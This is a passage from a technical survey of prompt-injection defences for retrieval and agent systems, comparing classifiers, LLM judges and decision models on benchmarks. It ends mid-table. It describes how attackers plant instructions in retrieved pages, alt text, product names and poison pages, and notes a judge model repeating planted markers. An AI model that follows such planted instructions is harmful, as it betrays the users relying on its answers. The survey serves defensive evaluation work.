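In both datasets, a positive label meant that the agent had just read an injection. The benign examples determined which shortcuts could also predict that label. A builder could make the same mistake with retrieved passages by adding payloads to forum posts and using encyclopedia articles as the benign texts. The classifier could then do well by recognising forum posts. To prevent this, the builder would need to include the original of every attacked post and a copy with a harmless sentence in place of the payload. The training data for nokast-secureRAG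 lacked some of this contrast because all of its shared-sentence pairs went into the test set. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report in *CAPTURE* that training on generated examples tailored to their context reduced both missed attacks and false alarms.

### Deleting the payload and keeping the passage

Wang and colleagues' DataFilter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads the user's request and the retrieved text, then copies out everything except the injection. This can preserve an answer that is in the same passage as the injection. INDIRECT-PIA has the same aim but doesn't rewrite the text.

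Wang and colleagues built the training data from about 19,000 examples in Alpaca, a public set of instructions with accompanying texts. To simulate an attack, they inserted the instruction from one example into the text of another, at the start, end or somewhere in between. The correct output was the original text. They also included each text without an injection, so that the model would learn to copy harmless text unchanged.

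Early versions sometimes invented an ending for the passage after deleting a payload. Wang and colleagues corrected this by cutting some training texts short and requiring the output to stop at the same point. Other versions repeated the passage endlessly, so the researchers added a special token to mark the end of the cleaned text.

DataFilter uses the user's request when selecting which instructions to keep. For example, a user who asks for a summary of an email listing the week's tasks needs all the commands in it. Against the most successful attack on each of three benchmarks, DataFilter cut the average ASR from over 40% to about 2%, and the quality of the agents' work fell by about 1%. On the InjecAgent payloads without an override phrase, where Prompt Guard 2 had almost no effect, DataFilter cut the ASR from 34.4% to 2.0%.

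Every simulated payload came from a different Alpaca example, so most were probably unrelated to the user's request. DataFilter may therefore have learned something close to MINE's assumption that payloads are off topic. It also needs much more compute than a classifier, because it has to write out everything it keeps. For ten 512-word passages, an 8-billion-parameter model would have to generate about 7,000 tokens before the answering model could start. For JSON data, the system has to filter each field separately, since rewriting the whole file could break its syntax.

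### The cost of keeping a classifier current

Computing is a small part of the work of training a classifier. Generating the nokast-secureRAG data and fine-tuning the model used about 44 watt-hours of electricity, less than a laptop battery typically holds. Finding out what attackers are writing and which harmless documents look similar is harder. Synthetic attacks are easy to produce, but they reflect the patterns of the model that generated them. Hard negatives, the harmless documents that look like attacks, have to resemble the operator's own documents, and a set built for banking tools may not help much with a library of repair manuals.

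Both kinds of example also go out of date, as phrase lists and thresholds do. Kale and Vishwanath tested their probes in new applications, which gives some idea of what happens when the benign text changes. Adding a third training application to the original two barely changed how well the probes ranked attacks above clean twins, so collecting more varied data doesn't always solve the problem.

For most operators, using a released classifier takes no more data collection or training than using MINE. Meta has already collected the data and trained its models, as have Li and colleagues, and anyone can download them and run them with a few lines of code. Li and colleagues' release page for PIGuard recorded about 18,000 downloads in a month. An operator without suitable hardware can rent the larger Prompt Guard 2 for $0.04 per million tokens, according to Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* page.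 At that price, checking ten passages per query costs about 28 cents per thousand queries.

This is a good reason to try a released classifier before building anything, but the operator also inherits the classifier's definition of an attack. When Meta dropped the label for embedded instructions, anyone who upgraded lost a category that matters to retrieval systems. However, the old label may partly explain why the first version flagged 69% of harmless records in the nokast-secureRAG test. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on text from the application, which means collecting labelled data after all. Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest starting with harmless passages that resemble attacks.

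## What does an LLM judge add, and what does it cost?

An operator can define what counts as an attack in an LLM judge's prompt, for example by adding a sentence that says planted advertisements are injections. A supervised classifier's definition comes from its training labels. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) identifies this flexibility as the advantage of LLM judges. But a large model has to read every passage and often takes several seconds to write its reply. Decision models also let the operator write the question, and they are much cheaper to run because they don't write a reply.

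### Running a judge

A judge's prompt usually defines an injection, marks the passage as untrusted and specifies the reply format. It can also include the user's question, as in Ghadamyari and Habibi's test. The question helps the judge recognise instructions that the user needs, but a judge that reads it can't run at indexing, when the user hasn't asked it yet.

The fastest way to get a score is to read the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply, as Liu did:

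score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2 for the shoe page, the score is 0.75. The model only has to process the prompt, and the score can take any value from 0 to 1. However, the operator needs access to these probabilities, which not every hosted model provides. The model also can't write out any reasoning before it answers.

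Alternatively, the model can write its verdict, often with reasons and a stated confidence. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for an attack probability, a decision and a short rationale. This took 3.9 seconds per text on average, and one text in twenty took more than 6.6 seconds. Lan and colleagues warn that a probability the model writes isn't equivalent to one calculated from token probabilities.

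### More reasoning and more models

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that screens messages to public-service chatbots in Singapore. The prompt tells the model to set aside any fictional or academic framing, assign the request to a category, rate its potential harm and write a critique of its own draft verdict, in that order. The model then gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The system converts the verdict and its confidence level into one of six scores, from 0 for "safe, high confidence" to 1 for "attack, high confidence", in steps of 0.2.

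Le and colleagues tested the judge on 770 benign chatbot messages and 159 attacks that GPT-4o generated and refined. The table shows some of the results at a threshold of 0.5. The FPRs are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Detector | Time | Recall | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.04 s | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.04 s | 39.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.53 s | 73.6% | 1.9% |
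| Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.52 s | 86.8% | 3.9% |
| Judge: Gemini 3 Flash preview | 2.02 s | 91.8% | 4.8% |
| Judge: GPT-5.1 | 4.04 s | 78.6% | 0.4% |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.88 s | 89.3% | 3.6% |

The judges did much better than the small classifiers, though many of the attacks were requests for harmful content, which Prompt Guard 2 isn't designed to catch. The figures for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails look wrong, because they imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 benign messages but only 59 of the 159 attacks. If its labels were accidentally reversed, its recall would be 63% and its FPR 0.4%, which would make it competitive with the judges.

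The structured prompt gave a higher F1 than a simpler prompt from OpenAI's Guardrails library with every model tested. The two prompts also differ in content, so the structured prompt's steps may not explain all of the gain. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning lowered F1 in every case, so the slowest setting isn't necessarily the most accurate.

This judge would need a different prompt to screen retrieved passages. Under its current categories, ordinary requests such as "create charts" are legitimate because a chatbot user is entitled to make them. A retrieved passage that requests a shoe advertisement would probably pass, since the request is neither harmful nor an attempt to bypass safety rules. The new prompt would have to tell the judge to treat instructions to the answering model as suspicious when they appear in a retrieved page, even if the same request would be harmless from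 a user.

Le and colleagues also combined judges by taking a weighted average of their scores. They chose the weights and threshold on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. GPT-5.1 alone had an F1 of 0.880. The best pair reached 0.896 and the best group of three 0.901, but every group of four did worse than the best three among its members. On a test set of this size, the gain from 0.880 to 0.901 is about half a dozen fewer mistakes. The judges can run at the same time, so they take only as long as the slowest one, but the operator pays for all of them.

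Another way to use several models is to have them argue. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) has one model argue that the text is an injection, another argue that it is benign, and a third read both arguments and give a verdict. The first two run in parallel, so checking a text takes three model calls but only two sequential steps. Wu and Maslowski compared this with a single judge on 5,000 LLMail-Inject attacks and 330 harmless NotInject prompts, using the same small model in every role. The table shows the results.

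| Model | Attacks caught, single judge | Attacks caught, CourtGuard | FPR, single judge | FPR, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With Gemma and Llama, CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms but missed many more attacks. Wu and Maslowski suggest that the argument for the defence makes the final model consider whether a text might be harmless. The argument may instead just make the model less likely to label any text an injection. Raising the threshold on a single judge's score could have the same effect at a third of the cost. Their tests can't distinguish these explanations, because neither system gives a numerical score.

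The choice of model made more difference than the courtroom arrangement. With nearly the same instructions, a single judge caught from 17% to 96% of the attacks, depending on the model. Wu and Maslowski refined the prompts on Gemma and reused them unchanged for the other two models, which may have put those models at a disadvantage. An operator who replaces the model behind a judge should therefore test the prompt again.

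### Written rules and a shorter text

Judges become less reliable and more expensive as the text gets longer, so *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) first finds the parts of the text that most influenced the answering model. After that model produces an answer or chooses an action, the system measures the attention from the output to each earlier token. It selects the three short stretches with the most attention, adds the 150 tokens before and 50 tokens after each, and gives the resulting text, about 630 tokens, to a judge.

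The judge also reads the user's task, the model's output and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. One rule exempts benign instructions that the task requires. An operator can add other rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of treating any attempt to promote a product as an injection, which would cover the shoe request. The judge writes a brief explanation, gives a verdict and copies out the injected instruction, which makes a wrong verdict easier to investigate than if the judge gave only a probability.

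On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several documents, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 13% to zero for plain payloads and from 34% to zero for payloads that combined several tricks. The answering model's score on clean questions fell only from 0.58 to 0.57. On summaries of government reports, AgentWatcher cut the two attack success rates from 86% to 6% and from 89% to 0%. PromptArmor, which asks a general model for a simpler yes-or-no verdict, left them at 85% and 89%.

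Most of AgentWatcher's protection must have come from the judge and its rules rather than from shortening the text. When Wang and colleagues gave the same judge the full text, the attack success rate rose by at most 7 percentage points on any dataset, and often didn't rise at all. The judge was a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 20,000 examples, so AgentWatcher as tested isn't training-free. However, Wang and colleagues report low attack success on most datasets even without fine-tuning.

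A single check took 8.2 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions, such as executing a command. A system that only answers questions takes no such actions, so it would have to check every answer or find another way to choose which ones to check. The check also runs after the answering model has read the payload, so it can block a bad answer but doesn't by itself replace it with a good one.

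### Decision models

Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* explains that decision models often read the text and all the questions in one forward pass, so answering takes about as much computation as reading the input. The output resembles the probability an ordinary language model gives to "Yes", but developers train decision models specifically to make such choices.

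The best-known example is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, TypeSafe trained it with Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the texts it scores 0.8 are attacks. Tom's Hardware also says that Jev can misclassify text, that it can respond to the literal wording of a question instead of its meaning, and that it is vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

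Goldstuck reports in *Decision engines are the next big hype* that hardly anyone had heard of Jev in mid-September 2026, and that OpenAI, AWS and Cloudflare had announced similar models by the start of October. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. At that price, checking ten 512-word passages per query costs about 29 cents per thousand queries, almost the same as renting Prompt Guard 2.

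### A direct comparison on retrieved pages

Ghadamyari and Habibi ran decision models and LLM judges on the same retrieved pages, using the 1,000 forum questions and attacked copies described earlier. They built the pages from Reddit threads and planted instructions to insert a marker, promote a product, change the subject, switch language or quote a marker back. Each instruction was in visible text or in one of eight less obvious places, such as an image's alt text. The collection also contained 4,000 unrelated pages, 300 hard negatives and 1,000 "poison pages" written with a question's wording so that they would outrank the relevant page.

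The retriever returned five passages per question. For each passage, each filter read up to 8,000 characters of HTML from its source page and scored whether the page instructs an AI, whether it is filler or designed to mislead, and whether it is relevant. The system dropped the passage if the first score exceeded a threshold, usually 0.5, or the second exceeded 0.95. It didn't use the third score.

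The table shows how well the first question separated attacked passages from all others. Kev, Tev1, Laya and Von are decision models with open weights, and Ghadamyari and Habibi used them without further training. The other three are general language models that wrote their scores as JSON. Tev1, Von and the smallest judge ran on only about a third of the questions.

| Filter | AUROC | Time per passage | Cost per 1,000 passages |
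|---|---|---|---|
| Kev (4B) | 0.94 | 76 ms | $0.015 |
| Tev1 (4B) | 0.85 | 223 ms | $0.045 |
| Laya (421M) | 0.75 | 28 ms | $0.006 |
| Von (395M) | 0.40 | 91 ms | $0.018 |
| Judge: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 903 ms | $0.034 |
| Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 1,147 ms | $0.148 |
| Judge: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.00 | 647 ms | $0.147 |

The two strong judges ranked the passages almost perfectly but cost ten times as much as Kev. The small judge did worse than Kev on every measure, despite having twice as many parameters. A general language model therefore isn't necessarily a better detector than a decision model, and an operator who uses a small judge to save money may lose most of the benefit.

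Ghadamyari and Habibi also tested two filters that read plain text, a perplexity filter and a classifier trained on 300 generated payloads. The classifier used TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in a text but rare elsewhere. Both filters had AUROCs of about 0.7, and Ghadamyari and Habibi describe their own versions of these methods as weak. Kev had an AUROC of 0.87 on plain text and 0.94 on HTML, but these scores aren't quite comparable because the HTML input covered more of the page than a single passage.

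The cost of Kev assumes a rented GPU that is always busy. At $0.72 an hour, the GPU costs about $17 a day regardless of traffic. The same money pays for the 70-billion-parameter judge to check nearly 12,000 queries with ten passages each, so an operator with fewer queries a day would spend less on the judge. The difference in delay could also be smaller than in the table, because a hosted judge can check ten passages at once. A single GPU running Kev on one passage at a time would need about 0.76 seconds for all ten.

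Ghadamyari and Habibi measured attack success on an 8-billion-parameter answering model told to ignore instructions in the retrieved text. They then added three existing defences, which they call the combined mitigations: removing hidden elements and most HTML tags, converting unusual characters to standard ones, and telling the model to cite a source for every sentence. The table shows the results of adding a filter to these mitigations. "Responsive" is the share of clean questions that the model's answer addressed.

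| Defence | ASR | FPR on hard negatives | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model only | 27.9% | – | 87.3% |
| Combined mitigations | 13.6% | – | 85.6% |
| Mitigations and TF-IDF | 10.6% | 1.1% | 84.8% |
| Mitigations and Laya | 8.6% | 19.9% | 73.7% |
| Mitigations and Kev, threshold 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.2% | 86.2% |
| Mitigations and Kev, threshold 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% | 85.8% |
| Mitigations and 70B judge | 0.4% | 18.3% | 86.6% |

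Adding Kev at a threshold of 0.5 stopped 86 attacks that had got past the mitigations, but let through 8 that had previously failed. On average, 5.7% of attacks still succeeded (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 7.2%), so the improvement is well supported for this set of attacks. That average is low partly because the mitigations alone had already stopped nearly all the payloads in hidden parts of the page. For instructions in plain visible text, attack success was 42% with the mitigations and 25% with Kev added. The 25% figure is more relevant to the shoe request than the average, because that request is in visible text.

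Kev's advantage over TF-IDF also depends on the mitigations, which clean the pages first. Used alone, TF-IDF, a very simple trained classifier, cut attack success to 15.6%, slightly better than the 16.8% for Kev, a 4-billion-parameter decision model. TF-IDF also raised fewer false alarms, but that test favored it because Ghadamyari and Habibi trained it on pages built from the same eight templates as the hard negatives.

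The judge stopped almost every attack without making answers to clean questions worse. It dropped 22% of the passages retrieved for clean questions, compared with 11% for Kev. But 98% of the dropped passages were poison pages, so it wrongly removed fewer than one in 200 retrieved passages. The 18.3% removal rate applies only to pages that give instructions to human readers, which were rare in this collection. In a library of repair manuals, most pages would be of this kind, and the judge would remove a large part of what users need.

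Some of those false alarms may be unrelated to injections, because the system also drops passages that the filter labels as filler, and the false positive rate counts both. A large model might well label hard negatives written from templates as filler. Having the judge check only for instructions could lower the rate, but it would probably also leave more poison pages in the prompt.

The judge is itself a language model reading hostile text, so a payload can sway it too. The 70-billion-parameter judge repeated the planted marker in 146 of its 1,529 replies about attacked pages, though it may sometimes have been quoting the marker as evidence.

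### Scores that are almost always 0 or 1

Raising the threshold, the usual way to reduce false positives, would have little effect on Ghadamyari and Habibi's judges, because 95% to 99% of their scores were exactly 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could change the decision on at most one passage in twenty. The 18.3% false positive rate would fall noticeably only if many of the wrongly flagged hard negatives scored between 0.5 and 0.9.

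A high AUROC doesn't rule out this problem. Suppose a judge scores 99% of attacks and 1% of benign passages as 1, and everything else as 0. Its AUROC is 0.99, but its only useful threshold flags 1% of benign passages, which is too many for an operator who needs a false positive rate of 0.1%. Le and colleagues' six scores allow at most five useful thresholds, which is better but still coarse.

Setting an LLM judge's threshold to miss as few attacks as possible can make it flag nearly all benign texts. For Lan and colleagues' judge, that threshold was 0.053 on 1,000 calibration examples. It missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the benign texts, presumably because at least one attack scored about as low as most of them. At a threshold of 0.5, on the main test set, the same judge flagged 13.0% of benign texts and missed 17.1% of attacks.

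An operator can instead rewrite the prompt, for example by adding a rule that instructions to a human reader don't count. This may remove those errors, but it can also change verdicts on other texts, so the operator has to rerun the whole test. Token probabilities, where available, would give a finer scale. A decision model provides one by design, so the table shows a range of operating points for Kev but only one for the judge.

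### Four false alarms in 186

Kev's low false positive rate makes it attractive as a filter, but the 2.2% figure comes from 4 errors on 186 retrieved hard negatives. If the 186 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6% to 5.4%. When a user's question retrieves ten such pages from a manual, Kev would wrongly remove at least one of them in about 6% of queries at the lower rate and about 43% at the upper rate.

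The real uncertainty is greater because the pages aren't independent. They all come from eight templates, and the same pages turned up for several questions. If Kev handles one page from a template correctly, it will probably handle the template's other pages correctly too, so the test covers closer to eight kinds of page than 186. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 raised the number of errors from 4 to 51, which is about what would happen if the pages from two of the eight templates crossed the threshold together.

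The difference between Kev's 4 errors and the judge's 34 is too large to be chance if the pages are independent, but it could reflect how each model handles just two or three templates. Before relying on either rate, an operator should run both filters on a few hundred instructional pages from their own collection. This test doesn't require any attacks, and the pages are easy to label when the operator trusts their source.

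### Whether a decision model is training-free

Kev and a prompted judge are training-free only in the broad sense described earlier, since they rely on training that someone else did. As Goldstuck points out about Jev, the operator can change the choices with each request without training a new classifier. How well the model answers still depends on how its developers trained it. Given the same pages and question, Kev had an AUROC of 0.94, while Von had 0.40 and tended to score attacked pages lower than clean ones.

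An operator has to test these models on labelled attacks to find the good one, so the attacks influence the choice of filter even if they never change a model's weights. Ghadamyari and Habibi chose the 0.5 threshold before seeing the results, which kept the results from influencing it, but their headline figure is for whichever of the four decision models scored best on their own test set.

Lan and colleagues provide a second test on 47,611 texts from four public benchmarks, using Jev instead of Kev. The recall and FPR in the table are at a threshold of 0.5.

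| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Recall | FPR | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% | 44 ms |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.8% | 191 ms |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.897 | 8.4% | 82.9% | 13.0% | 3,890 ms |

The order matches Ghadamyari and Habibi's, with the decision model between the small classifier and the large judge in both accuracy and time. However, all three results are poor. Jev missed almost two thirds of the attacks at the obvious threshold and caught one in eight at a 1% FPR. The detectors may have been responding partly to differences between the two main sources of text, because 86% of the attacks came from the BIPIA benchmark and 97% of the benign texts came from PIDS-Bench.

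On these texts, the average gap between Jev's probabilities and the actual share of attacks was 0.54, although its training was meant to make the probabilities reliable enough to act on without adjustment. Prompt Guard 2 had a gap of 0.57 after Lan and colleagues rescaled its scores with 2,000 labelled examples. Attacks made up 88% of the test set, far more than in real traffic, so neither gap is a good guide to how the scores would behave in use. But the gaps suggest that an operator can't assume a threshold of 0.5 will work well, and would need labelled attacks to measure how many a different threshold catches.

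Abnormal, an email security company, found a similar problem when it tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails. Most of the models, including all 34 open decision models, caught only a small fraction of attacks at the threshold where 99% of flagged emails were real attacks. OpenAI's decision model did much better, catching most of what one of the strongest general models caught. Detecting fraudulent emails is a different task from detecting injections, but both kinds of filter need to keep false alarms low because each one removes something the user may need.

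## Do scores on public benchmarks predict how a filter will perform?

A filter that catches most injections in one public benchmark may catch almost none in another. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in a benchmark of tool outputs. False-positive rates are more consistent across benchmarks, at least when the benchmarks contain similar kinds of text. Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised classifiers, because few researchers have tested training-free filters on the same data.

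### What the benchmarks contain

Benchmarks for injection filters contain user prompts, retrieved documents, and outputs that tools return to an agent, such as records and confirmations. A RAG filter checks retrieved documents, but only one of the five best-known benchmarks, BIPIA, consists mainly of them.

| Benchmark | Kind of text | Size | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | User prompts | 116 test texts | Recall, and a rough FPR |
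| NotInject | User prompts | 339 harmless texts | FPR only |
| BIPIA | Documents | 250 attack instructions in five tasks | Whether a model obeys; recall and FPR if the tester adds the clean documents |
| InjecAgent | Tool outputs | 1,054 attacked cases | Whether an agent obeys; recall |
| AgentDojo | Tool outputs | 97 tasks, 629 attack cases | Whether an agent obeys and still finishes its task |

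The sizes of InjecAgent and AgentDojo come from *IPI-proxy* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing web-browsing agents. The deepset figure comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). Only 56 of the 116 deepset test texts are benign, so one false alarm produces an FPR of 1.8%. A filter with no false alarms on those 56 could still have a true FPR of 5%.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark that measures how often models follow planted instructions. It inserts attacks at the beginning, middle or end of emails, news articles, tables and answers to programming questions. Some of the text attacks ask for an unrelated task, some change how the model does the user's task, and some aim at a specific malicious outcome. The shoe advertisement would probably belong in the last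 group.

BIPIA's size can be misleading because many of its prompts share the same text. For questions about news, the test half combines 100 articles, 75 attacks and 3 positions into 22,500 prompts. Each article appears in 225 prompts, so a filter that fails on one article could get all 225 wrong. BIPIA also inflates precision because it has far fewer benign texts than attacked ones. The version in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) has 175,000 attacked texts and 1,200 benign ones.

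InjecAgent and AgentDojo are better suited to testing agents than RAG systems. All of AgentDojo's injections try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money, which a system that only answers questions can't do.

### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to contain no injections. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every task, so he ran those calls without a language model or any attack and got 339 such outputs.

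He then planted an attack everywhere an attacker could write in the simulated environment. He ran the same calls again, so any change in an output had to come from the attack. He labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run and as benign if it didn't. With three attack templates, this gave 432 injected outputs and 585 benign ones.

Liu had first tried to label each output by searching it for the payload. AgentDojo breaks long lines when it formats its outputs, so the search missed every multi-line payload from one template. The outputs containing them were all labelled benign, and a detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

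For a second set of tool outputs, Liu used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It contains no attacks, so he added InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. This gave 584 injected outputs to compare with 1,533 benign ones. He also tested on BIPIA's emails, tables and code answers, but not on its news articles, which are the BIPIA texts most like what a RAG system retrieves.

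The table shows eight of the seventeen systems. The FPR column shows each detector's false positive rate on the clean AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold. The other columns show the share of injections caught at a 1% FPR.

| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
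| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge: Qwen2.5 7B | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge: Llama 3.1 8B | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is based on how often two benchmarks put a pair of detectors in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA did not help predict which did better on AgentDojo. It was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, so they agreed on just under two thirds of pairs.

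Liu cites Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison of nine guardrails, which used BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. But PIGuard ranked thirteenth of the fifteen classifiers on AgentDojo, so an operator who relied on the comparison could choose the wrong detector.

Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. On AgentDojo, a 1% FPR allows only five or six false alarms, so a few unusual benign outputs can change the threshold substantially. The 95% interval for the Llama judge runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard's intervals are much narrower, at 0.0% to 4.4% on AgentDojo and 93.1% to 96.1% on BIPIA, so chance is unlikely to explain its reversal.

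False-positive rates were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks, with about five in six pairs of filters ranked in the same order on both (Kendall's τ = 0.67). But ProtectAI v2's results showed that this consistency doesn't extend from prose to tool outputs.

Liu's most useful false-positive figures for retrieval come from 7,504 harmless chunks of software documentation, business email and educational web pages, each 80 to 220 words long. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.1% of them, Horizon-Labs 1.1%, PIGuard 9.4% and Prismor 57.7%. Prismor would be unusable on such a collection despite its good result on AgentDojo. Removing markup from the documentation cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on it from 24.6% to 5.6%, an easy improvement for anyone who indexes web pages. Liu didn't plant attacks in these chunks, so this test didn't measure which detector would catch the most injections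 in retrieved passages.

### What the detectors had already seen

PIGuard's training data, which its developers published, explains its result on BIPIA. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in it, some with attacks and some without. These inputs included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half but none from the test half. Testing only on attacks from the test half lowered PIGuard's recall from 97.9% to 95.1%, so it hadn't just memorised the attack strings.

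PIGuard's training data also included some of the clean documents, but probably too few to explain the score. It contained 31% of BIPIA's 100 emails, 22% of its 100 code samples and 0.3% of its 1,000 tables, or about 56 of the 1,200 clean documents in Liu's test.

InjecAgent allowed a more direct comparison because PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks, though as short prompts instead of parts of tool outputs. In the τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. The second figure is uncertain because only nine attacks were new, but there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped.

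By contrast, Liu found no attack strings from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in the five public sources of agent or tool-output injections in Horizon-Labs's training data. Those sources did contain other instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than whether they share attack strings with the test.

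The comparison within PIGuard supports this conclusion well, but the comparison between detectors is weaker evidence. Horizon-Labs is also a larger model than PIGuard and reads four times as much text at once. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs too, yet it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. Training one model on the same attacks in two forms would separate the effect of form from these other differences.

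The searches also found only exact copies, so they could have missed paraphrases. For most of the other detectors, Liu had only the developers' descriptions. Wolf Defender's developers report testing it on attacks derived from AgentDojo but haven't published its training data, so the attacks on which it scored 73.8% may not have been new to it.

Detection rates also depend on the type of attack. In Liu's breakdown of the BIPIA results, PIGuard caught 93% of instructions to do an unrelated task, the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and every other method in the breakdown caught at most 20%. The Qwen judge caught 69% of the code attacks that gather information but only 1% of the attacks that change how the model does the user's task. A different question in the judge's prompt might have given a better result.

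Fomin found a similar problem with classifiers trained on many datasets at once. He trained linear probes on about 105,000 texts from 18 collections. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same collections, but it fell to 0.912 when he held out each collection in turn and tested on it. With three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

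One cause of the drop is that many collections contain only attacks or only benign texts, so a classifier can score well by recognising which collection a text came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the collection, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But the drop didn't disappear when he looked only at collections with both kinds of text, and neither rebalancing the data nor three other standard remedies eliminated it.

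Models trained to resist injections can also do well on one test set and badly on another. *StruQ* (2024) reports that a model trained with BIPIA's defence followed the injected instructions in 7% of attacks on BIPIA's test set, but in 54% of attacks of one simple kind on a different test set.

### Changing the source of the prompts

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* evaluates several classifiers on four test sets. The classifiers were all trained on the same 694 prompts from deepset and two collections of harmful requests. The first test set contained other prompts from those sources. The other three came from sources absent from the training data: harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions, injections mixed with NotInject's harmless prompts, and an injection benchmark from the company Qualifire.

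The table shows results for a classifier based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) and two fine-tuned encoders. Each cell gives macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign texts), followed by TPR at 1% FPR.

| Test | TF-IDF | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources | 0.60 / 27.6% | 0.95 / 55.1% | 0.93 / 74.4% |
| Harmful requests, ordinary instructions | 0.50 / 11.1% | 0.75 / 43.6% | 0.75 / 33.7% |
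| Injections, NotInject | 0.81 / 23.2% | 0.64 / 11.1% | 0.73 / 35.2% |
| Qualifire | 0.67 / 3.8% | 0.64 / 10.0% | 0.64 / 9.8% |

The encoders scored much higher on familiar sources, but the word-frequency classifier had the highest macro-F1 of the three on both injection tests. ProtectAI v2, which the experiment used as released, varied even more. At a 5% FPR, it caught 33.3% of the Qualifire attacks but 0.3% of the attacks mixed with NotInject. All of these texts are user prompts, and many of the attacks are requests for harmful content, so the scores are weak evidence of how the filters would perform in retrieval.

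The experiment also shows why the tester should fix the threshold in advance. The macro-F1 scores use one threshold, chosen on 149 validation prompts, for every test. On Qualifire, RoBERTa ranked attacks above benign prompts more reliably than a simpler classifier built on sentence vectors, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.80. But its macro-F1 was lower, at 0.64 against 0.72, because the threshold that suited the validation prompts didn't suit the new ones. The TPRs at 1% FPR don't reflect this problem, since they use a new threshold for each test set, as Liu's do.

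### Attacks that never reach the answering model

Most benchmarks give the attacked text directly to the filter or the answering model. In a RAG system, an attacked document must first rank high enough to reach them, and adding a payload can change its rank. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, using attacks that try to get a shopping assistant to recommend a product.

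Yin and colleagues' system retrieves ten products for each query, has a language model rerank them, and passes the best five to an answering model that recommends three. They chose to attack products that ranked tenth. In one test they put the attacked listing directly into a fixed set of products, and in the other they indexed it and ran the whole system.

The table shows results for five of the seven attacks, averaged over two retrievers. The last column is calculated from the F1 score of the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 on equal numbers of clean and attacked listings.

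| Attack | Retrieved | Success, fixed set | Success, whole system | Caught by Prompt Guard 2 |
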